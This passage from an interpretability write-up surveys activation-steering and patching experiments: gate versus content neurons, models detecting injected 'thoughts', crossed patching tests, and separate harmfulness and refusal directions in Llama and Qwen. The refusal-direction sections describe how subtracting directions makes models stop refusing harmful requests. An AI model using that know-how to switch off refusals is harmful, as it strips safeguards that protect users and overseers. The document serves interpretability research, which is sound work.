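In the Qwen and Llama models, a researcher can raise the dose to more than four times the trigger before the text collapses. In Gemma, a switch with the same trigger would have no usable range. Liu attributes this to a single dimension that accounts for almost all of the length of Gemma's residual stream. As a result, a modest addition can overwhelm the other dimensions, where most of the computation happens.

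The last column is 1/√(1 + g²), the factor by which normalisation shrinks everything already in the stream. Normalisation is another reason to distrust a plateau, because it can make the curve level off without any gate. If a feature promotes a token directly and the model normalises the stream just before computing the logits, the feature's contribution is proportional to the alignment, which is 0.71 at g = 1, 0.89 at 2 and 0.95 at 3. Normalisation also shrinks the effect of the text, E, at high doses, whatever direction the researcher adds. Adding random directions at the same g would show how much of either change comes from normalisation alone.

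The ceiling is easier to predict than the trigger. The length of the stream relative to v gives the scale of the collapse dose, but the share of the variation between neurons that it explained within each of the first six models ranged from 40% to 97%. Liu found no way to compute the trigger from the weights, so researchers still have to find it with a sweep.

### Two neurons that switch a computation

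One of Liu's neurons, in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, switches the language of the output. At a suitable dose, the model answers the English question "What is a computer?" in Chinese, and the answer is still about computers. The language switched on all 12 test prompts, even with an instruction to answer only in English. The trigger was at an alignment of 0.32 and the ceiling at 0.84. Ten random neurons from the same layer, at comparable doses, never changed the language.

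At doses between the trigger and the ceiling, the answer stayed on the subject of the question. This is consistent with a gate, but also with a neuron that only promotes Chinese words. The logits help distinguish the two. The score for the switch at the first token barely moves at small doses, then climbs steeply and crosses zero near the measured trigger, so the threshold isn't just a product of turning logits into text. If the neuron only promoted Chinese words, the score should start to change at the smallest dose.

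Where the trigger appears depends on how much of the reply the researcher reads. At an alignment of 0.20, Chinese took 96 tokens to appear in at least half the replies, while at 0.28 it appeared at the first token. When Liu stopped the dose partway through, most replies continued in Chinese. With no dose at all, the model also continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when its reply already began in Chinese. The persistence therefore came from the Chinese text already in the reply rather than from a state left by the neuron.

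The other neuron, in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, makes the model multiply instead of add. Given "3+4=", the model writes "3 × 4 = 12". It starts giving correct products at an alignment between 0.3 and 0.4 and continues to do so up to high doses, with a ceiling at 0.84. It always multiplies the numbers in the prompt, so the neuron can't be supplying the answer. The neuron also had this effect when the prompt contained worked examples of addition.

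A simpler possible explanation for the change of operator, however, is that the neuron promotes the "×" sign and the model then solves the problem it has just written. The timing fits, because no product appeared within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses, and the change became visible only at the eighth token. Liu also compared the model's scores for the complete product and the complete sum without letting it generate text. The log-probability of the product minus that of the sum rose from −3.5 to about −0.4 but never became positive. The neuron therefore has some effect before the model writes anything, but the full switch depends on the text the model generates. Longer answers get lower scores, and products tend to be longer than sums, so the fact that the difference stayed below zero is less informative than its rise.

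Liu also describes this neuron somewhat inconsistently, saying in one place that the neuron writes directly along the direction that separates the two answers and in another that it writes away from that direction. Even if the neuron does select an operation inside the model, "plus" and "times" might be content for a single circuit, like "capital" and "language" in the earlier example.

### Why gradient scores miss such neurons

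Many searches for important components use gradients, which estimate how much the output would change after a very small edit. Gradients save a lot of computing because one backward pass through the network scores every neuron. But a small edit to a neuron with a threshold may have no effect.

Suppose that the logit difference between a new behaviour and the default depends on the dose in one of these two ways:

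neuron A: −4 + 40g²

neuron B: −4 + 2g

At a dose of g = 0, neuron A has a gradient of 0 and neuron B has a gradient of 2, so ranking the neurons by gradient puts B first. But A changes the behaviour at g ≈ 0.32, well below the dose at which a Qwen or Llama model's text collapses, while B would need g = 2, which is above that dose.

Gradients are also larger for neurons with longer output vectors. If one neuron's vector points the same way as another's but is ten times as long, each unit of activation has ten times the effect on the output. But the generated text also breaks down at a tenth of the activation, so the longer vector doesn't allow any more control over the output.

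Liu found that the gradient ranked the operator neuron last in a pool of 61 neurons. The same kind of score put the language neuron in the bottom few percent. Liu instead found both neurons by comparing activations on contrasting prompts and then dosing the candidates. Ranking neurons by curvature, the 40g² part of the example, put the operator neuron first in the pool of 61, but in a scan of 200 neurons in two other models, the neurons with the highest curvature had no effect on the operator. Liu tested only gradients at the model's current state, and methods that average gradients over a range of strengths might do better.

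### Gate features in the detection of injected concepts

Instead of varying the strength of a suspected gate and recording the output, as in the sweeps so far, a researcher can vary an input and record the gate's strength. Macar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, using a task that Lindsey had introduced. They tell the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its activations, then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. On half the trials, they add the direction for a word such as "bread" to the residual stream.

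In Lindsey's tests on Claude Opus 4.1, strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At those strengths and the best layer, the model detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials. The model tended to miss weaker injections. At higher strengths the concept dominated the reply, and one injection of "dust" made the model report a faint speck of dust instead of an injected thought.

Macar and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B, whose features they could examine with a published set of transcoders. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, at strength 4. The model reported an injected thought on about 38% of these trials and on none of the trials without an injection. They also measured forced naming, in which the reply starts with a prewritten statement that the model has detected a thought, and the model only has to say what the thought is about.

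The candidate gates were the 200 features that most favoured "No", ranked by their direct contribution to the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No". The top candidate, in layer 45, is active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no". In the sweep of injection strengths, it was most active at zero and became less active as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, so its activation curve is an inverted V.

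A single feature can't produce this curve by reading one direction, because its activation would only rise or only fall as the strength went from negative to positive. It needs earlier features that respond to different directions and suppress it. A simple version is

gate activity = max(0, 10 − 2·max(0, α) − 2·max(0, −α))

One of the inner terms grows when the injection strength α is positive, and the other grows when α is negative. The gate activity is 10 with no injection, 6 when α is 2 or −2, and 0 when α is 5 or −5.

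Macar and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of earlier features that could be the inner terms, and call these features evidence carriers. Each carrier's activation rises steadily as the injection along a direction it responds to gets stronger. Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as geological terms for "granite", and others respond to interjections and similar expressions in informal text. When the researchers reset all the top gate's carriers to their values without an injection, the gate's activation roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, which is direct evidence that the carriers suppress the gate.

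The model's behaviour also fits a circuit that responds to disturbances in either of two opposite directions. The researchers took pairs of concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. Both injections led the model to report a thought in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts it rarely detected. If a single linear direction pushed the model towards "Yes", reversing the injection would have pushed it towards "No".

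### Restoring the gates and suppressing them

The inverted V shows what controls the gate features, not what they do. To test their effect, Macar and colleagues changed the features' values directly:

| Intervention | Reports of an injected thought | Forced naming of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Reset gate features to their values without an injection | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| Reset 441,000 evidence carriers in the same way | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |
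| Copy gate features' values from an injected run into a clean one | At most 25.1% | Not measured |
| Copy evidence carriers' values in the same way | About 10.5% | Not measured |

The paper calls the resets "ablation", which is misleading for the gates. Each reset is an interchange intervention whose donor is the same prompt without an injection. It adds C − F times the feature's output direction to the stream, where F is the feature's activation on the injected run and C is its activation without the injection. An injection lowers a gate feature's activity, so the reset raises it again. Zero ablation would lower it further and, if the account is right, should make the model report more thoughts, not fewer. A reader who took "ablation" literally would conclude that detection depends on active gates, when it depends on suppressed ones.

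Resetting the gates removed about three-quarters of the reports but only a fifth of the correct forced answers, so information about the concept mostly reaches the answer without passing through the gates. Resetting the carriers removed about a third of the correct forced answers, which suggests that they carry more information about the concept than the gates do. This difference supports distinguishing features that control whether the model reports a thought from features that help specify what the thought is.

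It is less certain that the later features are gates in the sense used here. Macar and colleagues selected them because they promote "No" directly, so resetting them restores a push towards "No" in the stream. That alone would reduce the number of reports, even if no later computation depended on these features. Forced naming would still work, because the ready-made opening skips the choice between "Yes" and "No". Resetting or copying the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" had no comparable effect. So the model's default "No" seems to matter more than a push towards "Yes", but we'd also expect this result if the later features simply promoted that default.

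On this evidence, I'd be wrong to rule out either role, and a sweep of the gate features themselves would help to decide.

The researcher would hold the features' activity at several levels while injecting either "bread" or "trees", and measure the difference between the logits of those two words before the model writes anything. If the features gate the report, the choice of concept should affect this difference less as the features become more active. If they only promote "No", the choice of concept should have the same effect at every level.

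Copying the gates' suppressed values into the clean runs made the model report a thought on up to a quarter of trials, although nobody had injected one. If the features carry no content, the concept the model names on these trials should be unrelated to the donor's. Regular matches would mean that the features had carried over part of the concept.

The gates are only part of the mechanism. The top gate's activity correlates with detection at only −0.228, so on its own it only weakly predicts which concepts the model will notice. Macar and colleagues trained a single constant vector that raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points. With this vector in place, the top gate mattered less and features in the last few layers mattered more.

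## Setting gate and content from different inputs

A swap, a removal or a sweep usually edits one site, so the other variable keeps the value the recipient gives it. In a crossed design, the researcher sets both variables, taking the suspected gate's state from one run and the suspected content from another. Suppose the recipient's prompt says to ignore a text that gives London. One donor's prompt says to trust a text that gives Rome, and another's says to trust a text that gives Madrid. If the gate state can come from the Rome prompt and the content from the Madrid prompt, the toy model predicts:

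| Gate state from | Content from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Recipient | Paris |
| Recipient | Madrid prompt | Paris |
| Rome prompt | Recipient | London |
| Rome prompt | Madrid prompt | Madrid |

If Rome appears, the suspected gate site also carries the city. If Madrid appears while the gate is closed, the suspected content site probably holds a finished answer.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the general form of this intervention, with one base input and several source inputs that each supply the values for their own set of variables. A crossed test has two sources, while a simpler test uses one unrelated source. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copies attention-head outputs from a run in which the model reasons about one question into a run in which it answers another without reasoning.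 If the copied outputs still help, they must carry something more general than the first question's numbers and names.

### Ten positions or "none"

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossed test on a variant of the injected-thought task. Each prompt lists ten labelled words and explains that a researcher may have added a concept vector to the model's internal state at one of them. The model must give the label of the altered position or answer "none". The prompt is the same with or without an injection. The researchers take whichever of the eleven allowed answers has the highest logit at the first output position, so the model can't draw on anything it has already written, and nobody has to interpret a free-form reply. In the toy model's terms, "none" is the default response and the position is the content.

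The models were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B. The injected vector was three to six times as long as the residual stream at the chosen word. By the normalisation formula given earlier, this leaves the word's other signals at 32% to 16% of their usual strength, so these are large disturbances. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, and held back 100 of them for testing.

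They used digits, letters and number words as labels, each in normal and shuffled order. Averaged over these six settings, the three models gave the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of trials with an injection, and correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of trials without one. Llama, the second model, therefore reported a change in more than a third of the trials without an injection.

### Finding the gate heads and the router heads

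In the middle layers, the model's internal states at the last position of the prompt begin to differ between "none" answers and position answers. The ten injected positions become easy to tell apart later, and suddenly, at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for gates in the layers just before this transition.

They searched for a set of attention heads whose outputs, copied from an injected run into a clean one, would make the model report a position. For each head,

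new output = clean output + m × (injected output − clean output)

where m is 1 for a selected head and 0 for any other. Since m can't vary continuously, the search gave each head a continuous score, set m to 1 for the 32 highest scores, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent as if they had been used directly. The training objective rewarded position labels over "none". The researchers also fixed the later router heads' attention on the injected position during this search, so it had little reason to select heads that choose a position. A separate search found 32 heads whose clean outputs would suppress reports in an injected run.

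Both sets, which the paper calls gate heads, worked on new concepts and words. Opening the gates in clean runs raised position reports from 10.6% to 41.8% in Qwen, from 37.2% to 69.3% in Llama and from 12.2% to 62.6% in Gemma. Closing them in injected runs raised "none" answers from 37.7% to 81.5% in Qwen, from 25.3% to 60.7% in Llama and from 23.8% to 80.7% in Gemma. On validation data, the learned sets had larger effects than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. A set of 32 is only 3–4% of each model's heads, but it is a quarter of the candidates in Llama and Gemma.

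Router heads were easier to find. In injected runs, the researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its clean value and measured how much less often the model named the right position. Most heads made almost no difference. The largest drops came from two heads in Qwen, one in Llama and two in Gemma, all in the transition layer.

These heads attend to the token just after the injected word. When the researchers injected at one position but forced the router heads to attend to the token after another word, the models named the second position in 63%, 70% and 36% of trials, and the injected position in 2%, 4% and 28%. Gemma evidently has other ways to carry the location. As in the earlier list of capitals, the position works as content even though it is determined by where the head attends.

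### Four combinations of clean and injected outputs

The next experiment combined clean and injected outputs for the two groups of heads. The table shows how often the models reported any position, right or wrong. Each cell gives the rate for edits to a clean run, followed by the rate for edits to an injected run.

| Gate heads | Router heads | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
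| Clean | Clean | 10.6% / 16.6% | 37.2% / 38.6% | 12.2% / 20.6% |
| Clean | Injected | 14.1% / 23.7% | 42.7% / 46.1% | 9.8% / 26.3% |
| Injected | Clean | 36.2% / 50.7% | 67.7% / 68.4% | 42.7% / 61.8% |
| Injected | Injected | 50.3% / 62.3% | 73.7% / 74.7% | 61.7% / 76.2% |

The gate heads matter more than the router heads for whether the model reports a position. With clean gate heads, router outputs taken from an injected run restore few of the missing reports, and Qwen and Gemma still mostly answer "none". The gate heads must therefore also influence the answer by a route that bypasses the router heads. If they acted only by stopping the later router heads from finding the position, supplying the injected outputs would have restored the reports.

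Zou and colleagues acknowledge that both groups affect the report rate, and claim only that their main contributions differ. In clean Gemma runs, injected router outputs lower the rate by 2.4 percentage points when the gate heads are clean and raise it by 19.0 when the gate heads are also injected, a difference of 21.4 points. The difference is 10.6 points in Qwen but only 0.5 in Llama, so on this measure the effects of Llama's two groups are approximately additive.

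The researchers also used different sets of gate heads for the clean-run and injected-run figures, one to open the gate and the other to close it. The two sets share 18 heads in Qwen, 16 in Llama and 18 in Gemma. Random sets from the same layers would share about five in Qwen and eight in the others, so the overlap is greater than chance, but nearly half of each set is different. Redundancy could explain the difference, since the heads that are enough to start a report need not be the ones whose loss stops it. Using the same set to open and close the gate would be a stricter test of whether the model has one gate.

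### Which donor the answer follows

In the crossed test itself, the researchers started from a clean run and took gate outputs from an injection at one position and router outputs from an injection at another. They ran all 90 ordered pairs of different positions:

| Answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router donor's position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Gate donor's position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
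| Each of the other eight positions | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| "None" | 50% | 26% | 39% |

The "none" figures are what remains after subtracting the figures for all ten positions. In Qwen, about 76% of the position reports follow the router donor, calculated as 38.0 / (38.0 + 2.9 + 8 × 1.1). The same calculation gives 51% for Llama and 66% for Gemma.

The models make mistakes even without patching. In ordinary injected runs, 87% of Qwen's position reports are correct, 59% of Llama's and 87% of Gemma's. Llama's 51% is therefore close to the best we could expect, while Gemma's 66% is well below its 87% baseline. Gemma's shortfall fits the weaker control its router heads showed when the researchers redirected the heads' attention. Llama's 51% is an average over label settings with very different results. The router share is 78% with digits in order but 35% with shuffled digits, where Llama reports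 a position even on most clean trials.

The gate donor's position has little influence. Llama names it slightly less often than an unrelated position. Qwen names it more than twice as often as an unrelated position, so its gate heads probably carry some information about the location. Gemma also names it more often, but its rate varies too much between positions to be sure the difference is real.

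A gate should also work about equally well whichever position its donor comes from. Matching the donors seems to raise position reports from about 50% to 53% in Qwen and from 61% to 69% in Gemma, with no clear change in Llama. These estimates come from comparing the rates for all 100 pairs with those for the 90 mismatched pairs.

This is good evidence that different heads govern whether the model reports a change and where it says the change is, but weaker evidence that the first group gates the second. Suppose "none" has a logit of 5, the router heads add 4 to their chosen position, and open gate heads add 3 to all ten positions. The chosen position scores 7 when the gate heads are open, so the model names it, but only 4 when they are closed, so the model answers "none". These answers look like gating, although neither group changes the other's effect. The search could easily have selected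 heads like these, because it favored any head that raised position labels relative to "none". Researchers could separate the two accounts by calculating the interaction contrast for two positions of the router donor.

### A bias towards "yes"

Injecting a vector might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. Their strongest injection at the first layer raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when they asked whether the model had detected an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts correlated at 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength, and differed by 0.01 on average. The apparent detection accuracy of up to 97.3% came entirely from this general shift toward "yes".

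Larger models show some of the same bias. In one setting in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), injections made Qwen3-235B say in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The model reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias accounts for only part of the effect.

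*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also argues against a single "yes" direction, using an experiment that swapped parts of the injected vectors between concepts. The researchers split each vector into its component along the direction that best separated easily detected concepts from rarely detected ones, and the remainder. Replacing an easily detected concept's component with that of a rarely detected concept lowered the report rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing only the remainder lowered it to 44.4%, which a single direction can't explain.

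Asking which position received the injection removes much of the problem, since a general bias towards "yes" can't select one position out of ten. Hahami and colleagues found that the same Llama model could identify, with up to 88% accuracy, which of ten sentences had received an injection, though only for injections in early layers. The bias towards "yes" also can't explain why answers follow the router donor in the crossed test.

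A general push away from "none" would raise the report rate, so it could still explain part of what the gate heads do. A useful control would keep the ten labels and "none" but ask an unrelated question, such as which of the words names a fruit when none does. If opening the gate heads made the model pick a word there too, they would be controlling a general tendency to avoid "none" rather than reports of injections in particular.

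### Detecting any anomaly

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model might notice only that something is unusual, and not whether its activations were changed or its input was odd. They added trials without injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often called these trials injections. When the researchers added a third option, manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection.

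The ten-way task addresses part of this objection. The text is identical with and without an injection, so the models can't locate the injection from the words. When a listed word was replaced with the concept's name and nothing was injected, the models named that position in at most 11% of trials. Zou and colleagues also injected random vectors of the same length, and the models reported a position no more often than in clean runs. They conclude that the models aren't simply detecting any large deviation.

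That control is less decisive than it looks, because the researchers had selected the concepts, but not the random directions, for being easy to locate. Qwen located only 1.7% of the concepts that performed poorly in the screening.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They injected vectors into one of nine sentences, and base OLMo 3 32B identified the right sentence in 89.6% of trials. Half the trials used random directions, so the model must have located at least 79% of the random injections, even if it made no mistakes on concepts. Their task altered whole sentences and had no "none" option. Random directions may therefore provide usable location information in the ten-way task too, but fail to open the gate. A crossed test could check this by combining gate outputs from a concept injection with router outputs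 from a random one.

A model may not need much to locate the altered sentence, either. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify that sentence, and it reached 37.2% accuracy on an untrained model, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Naming the position shows that the model can use the trace the probe detects, but not that it can inspect its computation more generally.

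A simple detector could pass the ten-way task by measuring how unusual each position is and naming the most unusual one if it exceeds a threshold. Zou and colleagues accept that anomaly detection may be the first stage of the process, and do not treat it as an alternative to introspection. The objection matters less for distinguishing gates from content, because it concerns what activates the gate, and a gate can respond to any anomaly.

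### Gating heads after interventional training

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim et al., October 2026) applied the idea behind the crossed design to training. The researchers fine-tuned small models, mainly Llama-3.2-1B, to report the activation of one of their own neurons at a given token. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports matched the neuron's natural values on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to infer the value from other signals that correlate with it, which the paper calls causal bypass.

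Interventional training also overwrites the neuron with random values and rewards the model for reporting them. These values are independent of the text, so the model can't infer them from it. This training made reports of overwritten values much more accurate, with the largest gains in the middle layers, while reports of natural values stayed about as accurate as before.

Some of the attention heads that carry the signal in the trained models behave like gates. They attend little to the neuron's token when the neuron's value is ordinary, but strongly when the researchers push that value about ten standard deviations from its mean. In some heads, attention rises in both directions, forming a U shape, the reverse of the inverted V seen for gate features in Gemma 3 27B. Gating heads are more common among those that matter most for overwritten values, but some also matter for natural ones.

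A gate found with strong injections may therefore play a smaller role at ordinary values. In a head of this kind, the attention weight may act as the gate while the copied vector carries the neuron's value, so swapping the head's whole output would transfer both. A finer crossed test would take the attention weights from a run with an extreme value and the copied vectors from a run with an ordinary one.

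### Running a crossed test on a new feature

1. Choose a recipient with the gate closed and two donors with it open. Give all three different content, and make sure that no content leads to the default answer.
2. Find the two sites using other inputs, in pairs that differ only in the gate or only in the content. Fix the choice of sites before the crossed test.
3. Write down the answer that each combination should give if the roles are as suspected, and the answer it should give if the gate site also carries content.
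4. Run all four combinations. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that effects measured one component at a time need not predict the effect of patching the components together.
5. Copy the recipient's own values back in, and try random sites of the same size. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) adds donors that share the expected answer but reach it by a different computation. If they have the same effect, the swap may be transferring only the answer.
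6. Count every answer, including the default and answers that neither donor supplied. Also calculate the interaction contrast for the two donors' contents.
7. Exchange the donors' roles, then start from an open recipient and close the gate using the same sites. If closing it requires different components, report them as a separate group.

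## Telling a changed reading from a changed response

Most of the experiments so far recorded the model's answer to only one question, which often isn't enough to show what an edit changed. Suppose a user asks how to kill the lights in a room, and a researcher makes the model refuse by adding a direction to the residual stream. The direction may have changed the model's construal of the request, which is how the model interprets the text, as shown by its answers to several different questions about it. In that case, the model refuses because it interprets the request as dangerous. Or the direction may have changed only the response, so the model refuses even though it still interprets the request as harmless.

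A second question can separate these explanations if reading the request as harmful would lead the model to answer yes to it, even though the same reading leads it to refuse the request. One such question is whether the request could cause harm. If the model's reading has changed, it should answer yes. If it has only become more inclined to refuse, it should still answer no.

### Asking a question in both directions

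Yes-or-no questions need some care because an edit can simply favour one of the two words, as injections favoured "yes". Suppose version A of a question tells the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, while version B asks for "Certainly" if the request is harmless and "No" otherwise. Let m be the logit of "Certainly" minus the logit of "No". Let h measure how harmful the model takes the request to be, and let r be a push towards "Certainly" that is the same for every question. If the two influences add, then

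m(A) = r + h

m(B) = r − h

Half the difference between the two margins gives h, and half their sum gives r. With some invented numbers for a harmless request:

| Edit | m(A) | m(B) | Answers to A and B | h | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | +4 | No, Certainly | −4 | 0 |
| Reading changed to "harmful" | +4 | −4 | Certainly, No | +4 | 0 |
| "No" promoted | −10 | −2 | No, No | −4 | −6 |

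When an edit promotes "No", the model answers "No" both when asked whether the request could cause harm and when asked whether it is harmless. No single reading of the request gives both answers, so the edit must have affected the response. A researcher who asked only version A would see "No" before and after the edit, and could not tell it from an edit that did nothing.

### Two directions that both produce refusals

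Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a question like version A on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark where the model's turn begins. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction.

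To find out what each position represents, they tested requests whose harmfulness didn't match the model's response. They averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which average was closer to the activations for harmless requests that the model refused, and for harmful requests that it accepted. At the last instruction token, these mismatched requests were mostly closer to the average for requests with the same harmfulness. At the last template token, they were closer to the average for requests that got the same response.

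This is only evidence that a classifier could decode harmfulness and refusal from the two positions. To intervene, Zhao and colleagues computed two directions at each layer:

harmfulness direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), at the last instruction token

refusal direction = mean(refused) − mean(accepted), at the last template token

The two formulas use largely the same sets of prompts, though they seem to contrast different ones. The harmful examples were mainly ones the model refused, and the harmless examples were ones it accepted, so each contrast mixes harmfulness with refusal. The directions differ mainly in token position, yet they were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

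Adding either direction to the tokens of a harmless request could make the model refuse it. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of harmless requests. The refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where the model refused all of them. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, and the researchers suggest that representing a request as harmful is not always enough to make a model refuse it.

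### Inverting the reply

In the reply-inversion task, the prompt describes what the user wants and then asks whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. If the model takes a request to be more harmful, it should now give an affirmative word instead of a refusal. The results for Qwen2 were:

| Request | Edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
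| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract the refusal direction | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Stays "Certainly" |

Llama 3 gave similar results. The harmfulness direction therefore makes a model refuse when the request stands alone, but say "Certainly" when the question about harm follows it. A change in how the model reads the request explains both results. A feature that promoted refusals would have kept the answer at "No", and one that promoted "Certainly" would not have produced refusals.

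The harmfulness direction may also carry some information about the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of risk. For hate, harassment and violence, the harmfulness direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, while the refusal direction had an average similarity of 0.89 with the other refusal directions. They then subtracted harmfulness directions from requests in this category in Qwen2, using the best layer for each direction. Subtracting the category's own direction changed the answer to "No" every time, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time. Asking the model an open-ended question would test this further, because a model that took a harmless request to be harmful in a particular way should be able to name the danger.

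### Does the refusal direction only promote "No"?

All the effects of the refusal direction in the inversion task could come from shifting the model's preference between "No" and "Certainly". Adding the direction favours "No", which was already the answer for harmless requests, and subtracting it favours "Certainly", which was already the answer for harmful ones. In the notation above, the direction changes r but not h. Zhao and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that the direction mainly encodes surface-level refusal cues. But these cues could belong to a gate that starts a refusal, or they could be output-promoting features that raise the scores of "No" and similar words.

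In every wording of the question the researchers tried, "Certainly" meant harmful and "No" meant harmless. Version B would show whether the refusal direction produces "No" whichever meaning the word is given. Telling a gate from a promoter of "No" would take further questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France, with the same two words as answers. A general push towards "No" would make the model deny it, while a gate for refusal might make it decline to answer. Replacing the two words with "A" and "B" would remove the familiar refusal word.

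The direction probably does more than promote the word "No", because Llama 3 typically refuses with phrases such as "I can't provide information on". But it could still be promoting a set of opening phrases. Once the reply begins with "I can't", the model may complete the refusal without the direction's help, much as Qwen3-4B kept writing in Chinese when the text was already in Chinese.

The comparison also has a problem, because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to every token, including the question and the end of the template. They used the wider edit because the refusal direction had little effect when added only to the request. Some of the difference between the directions may come from where the edits were made, since an edit at the last tokens is close to the point where the model chooses a word. But the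 weak effect of editing only the request supports the claim that the refusal direction doesn't change how the model reads it. Testing both directions at both sets of positions would show how much position matters.

Even when a model reads a prompt correctly and computes a refusal, its reply may not be a refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that a persona direction in late layers can gate whether a computed refusal reaches the output.

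### The Jacobian lens

Harmfulness is one property, and questions about it often have only two possible answers. A stronger test would change a concept that many questions depend on, each with a different answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to find directions for thousands of concepts at once.

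A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each component of the final residual stream changes when someone makes a tiny change to each component of an earlier one. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h is the residual stream, t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average covers a thousand text samples. If u is the unembedding vector of a word, the word's lens direction at that layer is

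v = Jᵀu

Adding a little of a word's direction v to an activation raises that word's score at the current position or a later one, on average over many contexts. Scoring an activation against every word's direction gives a ranked list of words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the list for "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" includes "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

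Lens directions promote output by construction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that each one is, to a first approximation, the direction that most steeply raises its own word's score. If the "spider" direction made the model say "spider", that would therefore prove little about how the model reads its input. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the lens mixes predictions of the next few words with more lasting concepts, so a word's place in the list doesn't reveal which it is.

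But a direction that promotes a word on average may not promote it everywhere. In a version of the injected-thought task, Gurnee and colleagues added the "lightning" direction to the user's message. The model named lightning only at the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought.

To exchange two concepts, the researchers take their lens directions as the columns of a matrix V and find the activation's coordinates c along them, using the pseudoinverse V⁺:

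c = V⁺h

h′ = h + αV(swap(c) − c)

The function swap exchanges the two coordinates, and α is normally 1. If an activation has a coordinate of 5 for France and 1 for China, the exchange gives it 1 for France and 5 for China. Everything perpendicular to both directions stays the same. At α = 2 the coordinates become −3 and 9, which may be values that no ordinary text would produce.

### One exchange and several questions

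The same exchange can then follow the same text into different questions. The table shows examples from three experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Exchange | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| France for China | Name the capital | Paris | Beijing |
| | Name the language | French | Chinese |
| | Name the continent | Europe | Asia |
| Spanish for French, after a Spanish passage | Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
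| | Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| | Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| | Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| | Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties | Count the characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| | Give the first letter of that count | F | S |
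| | Continue the text with similar line breaks | Same line length | Same line length |

The model answered all three questions about France as if they were about China. A feature that only promoted "China" would have produced "China" as the answer each time. In the earlier experiment, exchanging "small" for "hot" changed the operand in three languages. The France experiments hold the edit fixed and vary the operation, so they test more directly whether a feature supplies content to several computations.

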